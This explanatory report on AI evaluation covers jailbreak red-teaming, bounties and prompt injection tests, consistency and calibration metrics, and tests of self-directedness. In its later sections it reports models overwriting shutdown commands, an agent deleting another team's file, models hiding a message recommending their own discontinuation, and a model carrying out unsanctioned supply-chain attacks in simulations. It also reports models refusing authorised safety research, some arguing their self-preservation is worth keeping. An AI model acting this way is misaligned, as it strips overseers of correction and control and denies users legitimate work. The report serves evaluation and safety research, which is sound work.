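Human experts are the most flexible adaptive attackers. The AI Security Institute measures how long its own red-teamers need to find a universal jailbreak. It counts a jailbreak as successful only if it extracts forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide it. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes because an already public attack worked on it. The second took more than seven hours, and the team had to develop a new attack.

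That is roughly a 40-fold increase, but it applies to one of the most heavily defended domains. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk about the institute's work, Davies described a system that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak. The institute attributes these differences mostly to how much each company invests in defences, and only slightly to how capable the model is.

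Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", with good reason. One team's time on one system comes with no margin of error. The time also depends on what other people have already published. The ten minutes it took to apply the known attack don't include the hours someone spent discovering it. Attackers can also achieve more in an hour as their methods improve, and the institute's red team develops more sophisticated methods whenever the defenders make progress. If the attackers were more skilled at the second test than at the first, the 40-fold figure understates how much the safeguards had improved.

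Automation makes expert hours an even less reliable measure of jailbreak resistance. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a program needs less patience and skill, and is limited mainly by the cost of running it and the risk that the developer notices the traffic.

### Crowds and bounties

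Testers can also find attackers who adapt by paying members of the public. Gray Swan has run 19 public competitions since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. Contestants aren't told which models they are attacking. In the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, 0.3% of attempts to break GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded, the lowest rate of any model, compared with 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the highest.

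An attempt here is one message from a contestant. If someone uses nine messages to set up an attack and succeeds with the tenth, that counts as one break in ten attempts, so the rate per conversation is higher than the rate per attempt. A small rate can still mean many breaks. If the contestants had spread their 5.7 million messages evenly over the 26 models, each model would have received about 220,000, and the hardest model to break, with a rate of 0.3%, would have been broken more than 600 times.

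Gray Swan reuses contestants' attacks in its benchmarks, so an attack developed by trial and error against one model becomes a ready-made attack on another. The benchmarks cover newer models than FAR.AI's July test. On biological misuse, a single attempt has a 2.9% chance of breaking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% of breaking GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI's models again do better than Google's, but by a much smaller margin than in July. The narrower margin is weak evidence that Google has caught up, because the two tests measure very different things, and a model can fail on one attempt in thirty without having any universal jailbreak.

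Software companies have long offered bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find and report security flaws. Anthropic offered one for a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. None succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025 as a challenge with eight levels. Four participants got past all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

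The filters, questions and participants all changed between the two tests, so the results are not a controlled comparison. Even so, the later version of the classifiers could be broken, so the first result was not proof that the classifiers were unbreakable. Anthropic first deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

### When the attacker is a third party

Someone who never talks to an AI agent can also attack it. In a prompt injection attack, a third party plants text in a web page, email or file, and the agent reads it during an ordinary task and treats it as an instruction. To test for this, researchers need an honest user with a legitimate task, a place where the attacker can write, and a harmful action that the user did not ask for, such as forwarding private documents to a stranger. As in other tests of agents, the judge has to check what the agent did, not just its final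 message. An agent that abandons its task whenever it meets odd text is safe but useless, so testers should also measure over-refusal by counting how many legitimate tasks the agent completes. The attacker usually can't see the agent's replies, which makes it harder to adapt, but can practise beforehand on their own account. A single planted text may then reach every agent that visits the page. Gray Swan collects such attacks in its competitions and has a separate benchmark for them.

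### From "not broken" to "resistant"

Suppose a team attacks a system and finds no jailbreak. The developer would like to conclude that the system is resistant to jailbreaks in real use. This conclusion requires five further premises:

1. The testers were as able as the people who will attack the system in earnest.
2. They had a comparable budget of time, money and attempts.
3. Their attacks covered the space of attacks that real attackers could use.
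4. The judge missed few successes.
5. The system has not changed since the test.

Skill makes a big difference, even with static attacks. Of FAR.AI's random combinations, 6.3% were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those the red-teamer assembled from the same building blocks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The red-teamer mostly succeeded in the domains where random search had also done best, so a random test can be a good guide to where a weak system is weakest. But it greatly underestimates how easily a skilled person can get through. Whether the first premise holds also depends on which attackers the developer has in mind. The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its own experts, but a foreign intelligence service might well be faster.

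The time allowed for a test can by itself decide the result. If the institute's red-teamers had stopped after six hours, they would not have found a universal jailbreak for the second of their two systems. A typical test lasts days or weeks, whereas attackers around the world can work on a popular product for months. They also share what they find, so an attack can draw on far more effort than any one attacker could put in.

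Statistics can contribute most to the premise of coverage. The earlier limit of 3/*n* on the rate of unseen failures is known in statistics as the rule of three. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

None of FAR.AI's 1,000 random combinations was a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, up to about 0.3% of combinations could still be universal jailbreaks, or up to about 300,000 in a space of 100 million. The 0.3% applies to combinations drawn as FAR.AI drew them, with equal numbers for each framing. FAR.AI's lower limit on cost comes from the same rule. That limit is the same for both models, and for Grok 4.5 in biology, but this doesn't show that their safeguards are equally strong.

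The 500 expert-made attacks lower this limit, though the exact amount is unknown. None of them worked either, so attacks of that quality could still have a success rate of up to 0.6%. On Grok 4.5, expert-made attacks were about 12 times as likely to work as random ones. If the same ratio held for Fable 5, the limit for random combinations would fall to about 0.05%, or 50,000 in 100 million. The true limit is probably higher, because the expert reused favourite components and the 500 attacks are therefore not independent.

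Running a hundred times as many static attacks would cut the limit a hundredfold, but the limit would still apply only to combinations of these 67 building blocks. An adaptive attacker does not draw from them at random, and may find an attack that lies outside them altogether. The lower limit would therefore be no evidence about what the Italian institute's adaptive searches, or an expert working for an afternoon, could achieve.

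FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6% of real successes, which matters because an attack must appear to succeed on 75% of requests to pass. If these misses were spread evenly across responses, an attack would have to actually succeed on about 98% of requests. In biology, where the judge missed a third of real successes, even an attack that always worked would then score only 67% and fail. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass in biology. But they may partly explain why the test found no universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

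The judge's miss rate is unknown for the strongest systems. The researchers' check included 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but final review found no successful attacks among them, so they can't be used to measure how often the judge misses one. All the evidence about missed successes comes from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A response that gets past stronger filters might be more guarded or more oddly phrased than the ones from those two systems, and so harder for the judge to recognise.

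The last premise, that the system has not changed, was no longer true within weeks for Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, when no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Three days later the US government barred non-US citizens from using it, and Anthropic withdrew it from everyone, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. A report from researchers at Amazon led to this. They had gotten the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply code that exploited one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

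Anthropic put Fable 5 back online on 1 July with a new classifier. The Decoder reported that the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during everyday programming. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, so its result applies to the revised system. Any test from early June was of a version that no longer exists, although it had the same name.

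The episode also shows how much depends on what counts as a successful jailbreak. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that other available models could do the same work. Its claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak remained true throughout, but the government acted anyway. To make such disputes easier to settle, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has proposed a grading system, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The system would rate each jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use, much as security engineers already rate software flaws.

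### What a higher price buys

Developers generally do not claim their safeguards are unbreakable. In its statement on the government's order, Anthropic said it suspected that no company could currently achieve perfect resistance, and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 eventually. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of defence, including monitoring for misuse and safeguards that block requests.

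The case for this approach is that real attackers have limited money, skill and patience. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break will stop most people who would have tried a ten-minute attack from a public forum. An attacker who has to make thousands of attempts also gives the developer more chances to notice and ban the account. And a developer that hosts its own model can block a jailbreak after discovering it, so the jailbreak may not work for long.

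The main objection is that an attacker whom Fable 5 turns away can try Grok 4.5, where a jailbreak cost FAR.AI $58 on average. Timm and colleagues make this argument themselves, and therefore want a minimum standard for all leading models. The objection is strongest when the poorly defended model is nearly as capable as the well-defended one. If only the well-defended model can do what the attacker wants, a cheap jailbreak for another model is of little use.

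Models that anyone can download pose a harder problem, because their developers cannot withdraw or repair copies that have already been downloaded. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that an attacker can reuse a single attack, unchanged, for many different requests to one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so even people with little skill could obtain harmful content on a large scale. Users can also remove a downloaded model's refusal training at little cost.

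The AI Security Institute therefore defends safeguards mainly as a way to gain time. Once the leading models have a dangerous capability, building other models with it becomes steadily cheaper, and some of those will be poorly protected. Strong safeguards on the most capable systems delay cheap, widespread access to the capability. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare, for instance by using the same models to find and repair vulnerable software. In December 2025, it estimated that downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the gap is still about that long, even a perfect safeguard on a leading model would delay misuse of a new capability by less than a year.

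## Predictability: consistency, robustness and foreseeable failure

People who use an AI system for daily work need it to succeed every time, or at least to know when it won't, whereas an attacker needs it to fail only once. Reliability was the top concern in an Anthropic survey of 81,000 users (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, 2026).

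Predictability has three senses, and a system can have one without the others. Consistency means the same input gives the same result. Robustness means the result stays the same under changes that should not affect it, such as rewording a question or reordering the columns of a table. Foreseeability means someone can say beforehand where the system will fail.

A system can be predictable in all three senses without being good. A chatbot that gets every historical date wrong by exactly one year fits this description, and its users could correct for the error. If a chatbot instead gives a wrong answer at random one time in twenty, almost certainly between 430 and 570 of 10,000 answers will be wrong, so an insurer covering all of them could set a price. But a user wants to know whether the next answer will be wrong, and nobody can predict that.

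Prunty and colleagues argue that companies choosing where to use AI should care more about predictability than about the average success rate. They compare an AI system to a high jumper. If a coach knows that an athlete can clear two metres, she can predict what will happen at any height. If she knows only that the athlete has cleared 85% of bars, she can predict very little, because she doesn't know how high the bars were. Staff can take over the tasks that a system is known to fail at, but if it fails at random, someone has to check everything it does. The argument works only if the system succeeds often enough to be worth having.

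Some failures are easy to foresee from a model's test results. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes a test of visual tasks, such as counting tangled loops, on which three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models at the time, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task. There were only five problems of each kind, so a zero on any one kind is weak evidence, but the overall score was low enough to predict that GPT-5.5 would fail at most similar tasks.

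### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers measure consistency by giving a system the same task several times. Any-run success, often written pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. It matters for an attacker who can keep trying, or for a programmer who can test ten drafts and keep the one that works. All-runs success, written pass^*k*, is the chance that every run succeeds, which matters to a company whose system handles the same kind of request every day with nobody checking the output.

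Suppose two agents both succeed on 90% of single runs. An erratic agent has a 90% chance of passing each run of any task, while a steady agent always passes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth. If each task is run eight times, the erratic agent has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of passing all eight runs of a given task.

| Agent | One run | At least one of eight runs | All eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
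| Erratic | 90% | Almost 100% | 43% |
| Steady | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If an agent succeeds on 90% of single runs on average and its runs are independent, it will succeed on all eight runs of a task between 43% and 90% of the time, depending on how unevenly its failures are spread across tasks.

The two agents also need different remedies. Running the erratic agent three times and taking the majority answer raises its success rate from 90% to 97%, as long as the runs are independent and the answers are easy to compare. The steady agent gains nothing from this, but if its owners can identify the tenth of tasks it fails, they can give those to a person and trust it with the rest.

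Testers can estimate both figures from a modest number of runs. If *c* out of *n* runs succeed, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, then

all-runs success = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

any-run success = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

For example, if a system succeeds on five of six runs, five of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain no failure, and all 15 contain at least one success. Its estimated all-runs success over four runs is therefore one in three, and its estimated any-run success is 100%.

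### Humanity's First Exam

Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used these measures in *Humanity's First Exam* to test leading models on simple questions. They wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four, where each family tests the same skill with different names, wording or layout. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They ran each question six times on 18 models. Their strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four runs each, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

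The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single run, but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. The table gives results for five of the 18 models.

| Model | One run | At least one of four runs | All four runs | All 16 runs in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
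| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Small differences on a single run become large ones on the strict score, which covers 16 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single run and 29.4 points behind on the strict score. Over-refusal accounts for part of the larger gap. Opus 5.5 refused these harmless questions 1.6% of the time, and its strict score would have been 67.4% if those refusals had counted as correct.

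Subtracting the all-four figure from the any-of-four figure gives the chance that four runs on the same question have mixed results. This is 31% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so its success often depends on luck. It is 0.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, which therefore behaves much like the steady agent. It fails on about 2% of the questions, nearly always the same ones.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these questions for lack of ability, because nearly every model got at least one of the 16 answers right in almost every family. This is weak evidence, since a model gets full credit for a family by solving any one of four different questions. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and these failures look more like gaps in ability than occasional lapses.

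The scores also don't show how often models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers deliberately kept only questions that at least one model from an earlier group had got wrong. To check that the questions were easy for people, four people tried the first question of each family without any tools, and the researchers dropped the family if fewer than three succeeded. Even on the remaining questions, people were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the single-run score of the best models. No person answered the same question repeatedly, so there is no human equivalent of the strict score.

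About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. That share is partly due to the number of questions that include an image (58%), but the nine best models also had lower strict scores on those questions (64% to 89%) than on text (83% to 97%). More reasoning hardly improves performance on vision tasks. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3 points on vision.

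People found the visual questions the easiest. Across 19 kinds of question, models tended to do worse where people did better (the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64). A manager who expects an AI system to struggle with the same tasks as her staff will often check the wrong parts of its work.

### Changes that should not matter

The families in Humanity's First Exam also test robustness. Among the 12 best models, when a family had any failures, they were usually confined to one of its four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three versions had 11 wrong answers in total. Either the models were sensitive to the same superficial change, or that version was harder in some way that the researchers missed. The second explanation is possible because a robustness test always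 depends on someone's judgement that a change should make no difference.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents on longer tasks. They used GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that require web browsing and file handling, and 26 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, in which the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made the agent's tools fail 20% of the time.

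Their measure of consistency is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task. The steady agent above scores 1, and the erratic agent scores about 0.64 if it runs each task many times. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, which is right if consistency is separate from quality. With only five runs per task, though, chance inflates the scores. An agent that succeeded or failed on the toss of a coin would average 0.2 instead of 0.

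Consistency was low for all 15 models. Where the developer's interface allowed it, the researchers set the temperature to zero, so that the model always took the most probable next piece of text. Results still varied because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they are processing at once. When two continuations are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and in a long task everything after that point may then go differently.

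Robustness is accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, with a maximum of 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% when the researchers reword its instructions scores 0.9. Most models did well when tools failed or data formats changed, but some handled rewording much better than others. The ratio can miss some problems. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, it still scores 1, even though people who relied on it for the first ten tasks no longer can.

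Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of model releases, up to mid-2026, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose quickly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of solving the same problem. In Humanity's First Exam, by contrast, the newest models hardly vary at all, but that study used short questions, which give a model few chances to go wrong, while Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on jobs with many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one failed step ruins the job, a 50-step job succeeds only about 60% of the time. The models that did best on Google's exam are also newer than any in the agent study, so agents may have improved since.

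A model can be too consistent. Some companies use language models in place of people in opinion surveys, and *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares the two. When a question was reworded, people gave the same answer about 85% of the time. Eight of the nine models did so every time, which is an error for a model that is supposed to imitate the public.

### Calibration

Even when a system cannot avoid failure, its stated confidence may indicate when failure is likely. Calibration is the match between that confidence and the system's accuracy. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on 100 tasks and gets 80 right, and reports 60% confidence on another 100 and gets 60 right. It is well calibrated at 60% but overconfident by ten percentage points at 90%. The average of the two gaps, weighted by the number of tasks, is a calibration error of five percentage points.

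Good calibration alone doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. If an agent reports 80% confidence on every task and gets 80% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for successes and failures. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often an agent reports higher confidence on a task it got right than on one it got wrong. They combine the two in the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The agent that always reports 80% has a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.16. An agent that reported 100% on every success and 0% on every failure would score 0, the best possible score.

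The researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished a task. Recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. Discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures, generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. An agent's average confidence can therefore be about right even though its confidence on a particular research task is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct.

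Mistakes in a benchmark can make a system look badly calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. On the full set, agents that solved a task correctly and reported high confidence were sometimes marked wrong because of a mistake in the answer key, which made them look overconfident.

Models also express doubt in words. In Humanity's First Exam, Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Hedging would be a useful warning of error if the same models hedged less when they were right, but the researchers did not check the correct answers for it.

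### Predicting success from the demands of a task

A self-rating given after the work is finished comes too late to help someone decide whether to use the system. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to predict success from the task itself. *Nature* published the final version under the same title in April 2026 (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

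Their method puts tasks and systems on the same 18 scales, which include logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model rates how much each question demands on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more, following written rules that people can check. A system's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is only 2 and the task demands 4.

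The researchers applied this to a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, which had abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. Typical questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demand only 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model solved 90.5% of them. Questions from the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, demand around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model solved 13.3% of them. Both benchmarks are supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, but anyone who used one score to predict the other would have been badly wrong.

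Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to predict results on single questions, using the demand ratings of 16,108 questions and the results of 15 models. They then measured how often the program gave a question that a model had answered correctly a higher chance of success than one it had got wrong. A benchmark average gives every question the same chance, so it would score 50% on this test. The program ranked the pair correctly 84% of the time for questions like those it had trained on, 81% for new kinds of task and 75% for new benchmarks. Its calibration error was between one and four percentage points.

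An accuracy of 75% is useful for choosing between models or deciding which answers to check first. It is too low to let a system work unsupervised on the tasks that the program marks as safe, at least where mistakes have serious consequences. The drop on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models, partly because the collection had few questions hard enough that they would fail. The strongest of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, which is now old. The scales cover only text, so they can't predict the visual errors that made up most of the failures in Humanity's First Exam.

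Two later studies extend the method. In one, Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six fields which abilities their work requires, so that a company can compare those requirements with the profile of an AI system. The employees rated only how important each ability was, not how much of it a task demands. This comparison can help a company decide where to try out a system, but it can't predict whether the system will succeed.

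*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's propensities, as well as its capabilities, to predict its performance. More ability never hurts, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. Suppose a model must choose between a guaranteed $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so both fail, however good they are at arithmetic. The paper's formula therefore gives the highest chance of success when the tendency is within a range that suits the task, and a lower chance on either side. Capabilities and propensities together predicted results on new tasks better than either did alone.

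### How circumstances change behaviour

Some kinds of behaviour can be judged only by whether a system breaks a rule. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured which features of a situation make a model more likely to break one. In each of its 11 scenarios, a model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive can hide a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features of the scenarios randomly and independently, and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

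Six of the features were chosen because a system pursuing its own goals should respond to them. These included a conflict between its goals and those of its users, and a threat to replace it. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to consult people or act independently.

The researchers expressed each feature's effect as a multiplier on the odds. If a model hides the message in 10% of runs, the odds are 1 to 9. A feature that multiplies the odds by 1.5 raises the rate to about 14%, and two such features together raise it to 20%. Odds ratios make effects on rare and common behaviour comparable. A rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in the odds than one from 50% to 54%, though both are four percentage points. The formula assumes that each feature has the same effect whatever the others are, so it would miss features that are dangerous only in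 combination.

The features with the largest effects were an explicit goal in the model's instructions, a conflict between the model's goals and its users', an instruction to avoid actions people would disapprove of, and instructions about acting independently. The first two changed the odds by a factor of roughly 1.5, according to AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study. Where either had a clear effect on a model in a scenario, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Threats to the model predicted its behaviour less consistently, and whether breaking the rule would achieve anything made little difference.

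The researchers could therefore often predict which way a change would push a model's behaviour, but that falls well short of predicting how often the model will break a rule. Some effects went in opposite directions for different developers' models. For example, more irrelevant text made Anthropic's models break rules more often and Meta's less often, while Google's hardly changed. This is a failure of robustness, and nobody could have predicted its direction without testing each family of models.

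The behaviour was so rare that the first versions of the scenarios typically produced no cases, and the researchers had to modify them until some appeared. This can lead to circular reasoning. If someone adjusts a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, removing the threat will probably reduce the misbehaviour, but so might any other change to the scenario. To avoid this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on random combinations of features and models. This makes their comparison between features more trustworthy, but the absolute rates still come from scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour, so forecasting how often a rare failure will occur among millions of real users requires a different kind of evidence.

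### When the system changes

Like the jailbreak tests of Fable 5, these predictions apply only to one version of a system. Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash before Kelly and colleagues could run their test, so they had to leave the older model out. A company that had tested its product with 3.5 Flash would have been using 3.6 Flash from then on, even if it had not changed its own software.

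Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7% on the strict score in Humanity's First Exam, up from 49.7% for Fable 5.1. These averages don't show whether the newer model fails on some questions that the older one got right, which are the failures that would surprise existing users. A new version can also be worse in some respects. AISI reported in September 2026 that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

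A model's settings can matter as much as its version. Lowering reasoning effort from the highest level to the lowest reduced the strict score of GPT-6.2 Astra from 92.4% to 74.3%, and that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 67.6% to 35.3%. Test results at full effort are therefore a poor guide to how a model will perform in a product that runs it at low effort to save money.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time, even when the agent stays the same, because websites and databases change. Repeating a full benchmark can cost hundreds of dollars per run, but a short test may be enough to show whether the average score has changed. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) used the known difficulty of 500 coding tasks to choose the most informative ones for each new agent. With 25 tasks chosen this way, it predicted the agent's score on all 500 with an average error of 3.2 points, compared with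 7 points for the success rate on 25 random tasks. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimates separate effects for the model and for the scaffold, the software that lets the model act as an agent, and adds them to predict how a new combination will perform. Both methods rely on difficulty ratings from older agents, so a new version that fails in ways older agents did not could pass the short test and still surprise its users.

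## Self-directedness: testing for aims and actions nobody asked for

An agent can be predictable and still do things nobody asked for. Self-directedness means pursuing goals, or using methods, that nobody with authority over the system requested or allowed. Suppose a company tells an agent to back up a database. If the agent also copies itself to another server, it is pursuing a goal nobody gave it. If it only makes the backup, but logs in with an administrator's password it came across, it is doing the assigned task by a method nobody allowed.

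It is often hard to tell from the act alone whether an agent was self-directed. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent in one of Gray Swan's tests that had to free up space in a build cache, a store of ready-made software parts that several teams share. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. It may have put its task ahead of other people's work, or it may have failed to notice that anyone needed the file, which would be an error. If an attacker had planted a note telling agents to delete the file, it would have been serving the attacker's aim, and the company would need better protection against prompt injection. If the instructions had cast the agent as a ruthless optimiser, it might just have been playing that role.

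Testers can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They can put a clear notice on the file, remove any text an outsider could have written, and reword the instructions neutrally. If the agent still deletes the file, self-directedness becomes the most likely explanation. The distinction matters because a clear notice would fix an error but would not stop an agent that ignores other people's claims.

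Self-directedness also differs from autonomy, which is how much a system can do without help. An agent may work alone for a week without departing from its instructions, and a chatbot may overstep in its first reply. Autonomy still increases the risk, because an agent that works unattended has more opportunities to overstep and fewer people watching it.

### A shutdown notice in the middle of a task

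In a shutdown test, testers tell a model to stop running partway through a task and record whether it complies or interferes. In an experiment by Palisade Research, models solving a series of maths problems received a request to shut themselves down. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object in *Lessons from a Chimp* that a model in such a test often has two conflicting instructions, to finish the work and to shut down. They argue that nobody would see a threat to humanity in a model that wavered between two desserts because it had to recommend one but had learned that the other was better.

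A model that keeps working after a shutdown notice might be confused about which instruction takes priority, intent on finishing the task, or driven to keep itself running. Three changes to the test would help distinguish these explanations, because each predicts a different pattern of results.

| Change to the test | Confusion about priorities | Drive to finish the task | Drive to keep running |
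|---|---|---|---|
| State clearly that the shutdown notice overrides the task | Complies | Keeps working | Keeps working |
| Send the notice after the last problem | Complies | Complies | Resists |
| Replace the shutdown with an order to switch to another task | Often ignores the order | Ignores the order | Complies |

Palisade's explicit instruction resembles the first row. Uncertainty about which instruction took priority probably doesn't fully explain why some models interfered anyway, but they may still have done so to finish the maths.

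Real models vary from run to run, so testers have to compare rates. Suppose a model blocks the shutdown in 40% of runs and ignores an order to switch tasks in 38%. Most of the behaviour then has nothing to do with being switched off. But with 100 runs of each kind, the two-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the model could still have a sizeable drive to keep running. Narrowing the margin to two points would take about 4,600 runs of each kind.

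Another control is to vary whether interfering would work. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that a model with a drive for self-preservation should interfere more often when it can change the outcome. They also warn that a drop in interference can have more than one explanation. A new model that interferes with shutdown less often than its predecessor may care less about its own survival, or it may have learned not to interfere with procedures people set up. In the second case, it might still act to protect itself if it learned from an email that it would be replaced and there was no shutdown procedure to respect.

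### Chances to sabotage

A sabotage test needs a task that the model might have some reason to spoil, a way to spoil it unnoticed, and a clear standard for good work. AISI built such a test around AI companies' own safety research, where a model that secretly did bad work could make its successors less safe.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and had to help change or monitor the behaviour of an AI model. Another language model played the user and invented the results of the assistant's commands. The researchers varied four features of the scenarios:

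- the purpose of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or just better at maths
- the method, such as writing training data or choosing a monitoring program
- whether the research would change the assistant itself or some other model
- whether the assistant worked alone or with a user

A language model graded the transcripts and flagged a small share as sabotage. The researchers read a subset of the flagged transcripts, and every one they read was a false alarm. In most, the assistant had done something less than ideal but had given a reasonable justification. Their best guess is that the models occasionally misunderstood the scenario. They confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models, though the evidence is weaker for GPT-5 because they could not see its full reasoning.

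But Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work. Refusals depended mainly on the purpose of the research. Comparison with a control condition, which a single transcript can't provide, showed that it made no difference overall whether the assistant itself was the model being revised, so self-protection is a poor explanation.

Open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, because the company can see it and give the job to someone else. But the models still turned down authorised work because of their own objections. Some of these objections should worry a developer, such as the claim that a model's self-preservation is sometimes worth keeping. The models also sometimes argued that an AI system should not take part in its own training without human approval, which shows respect for human control.

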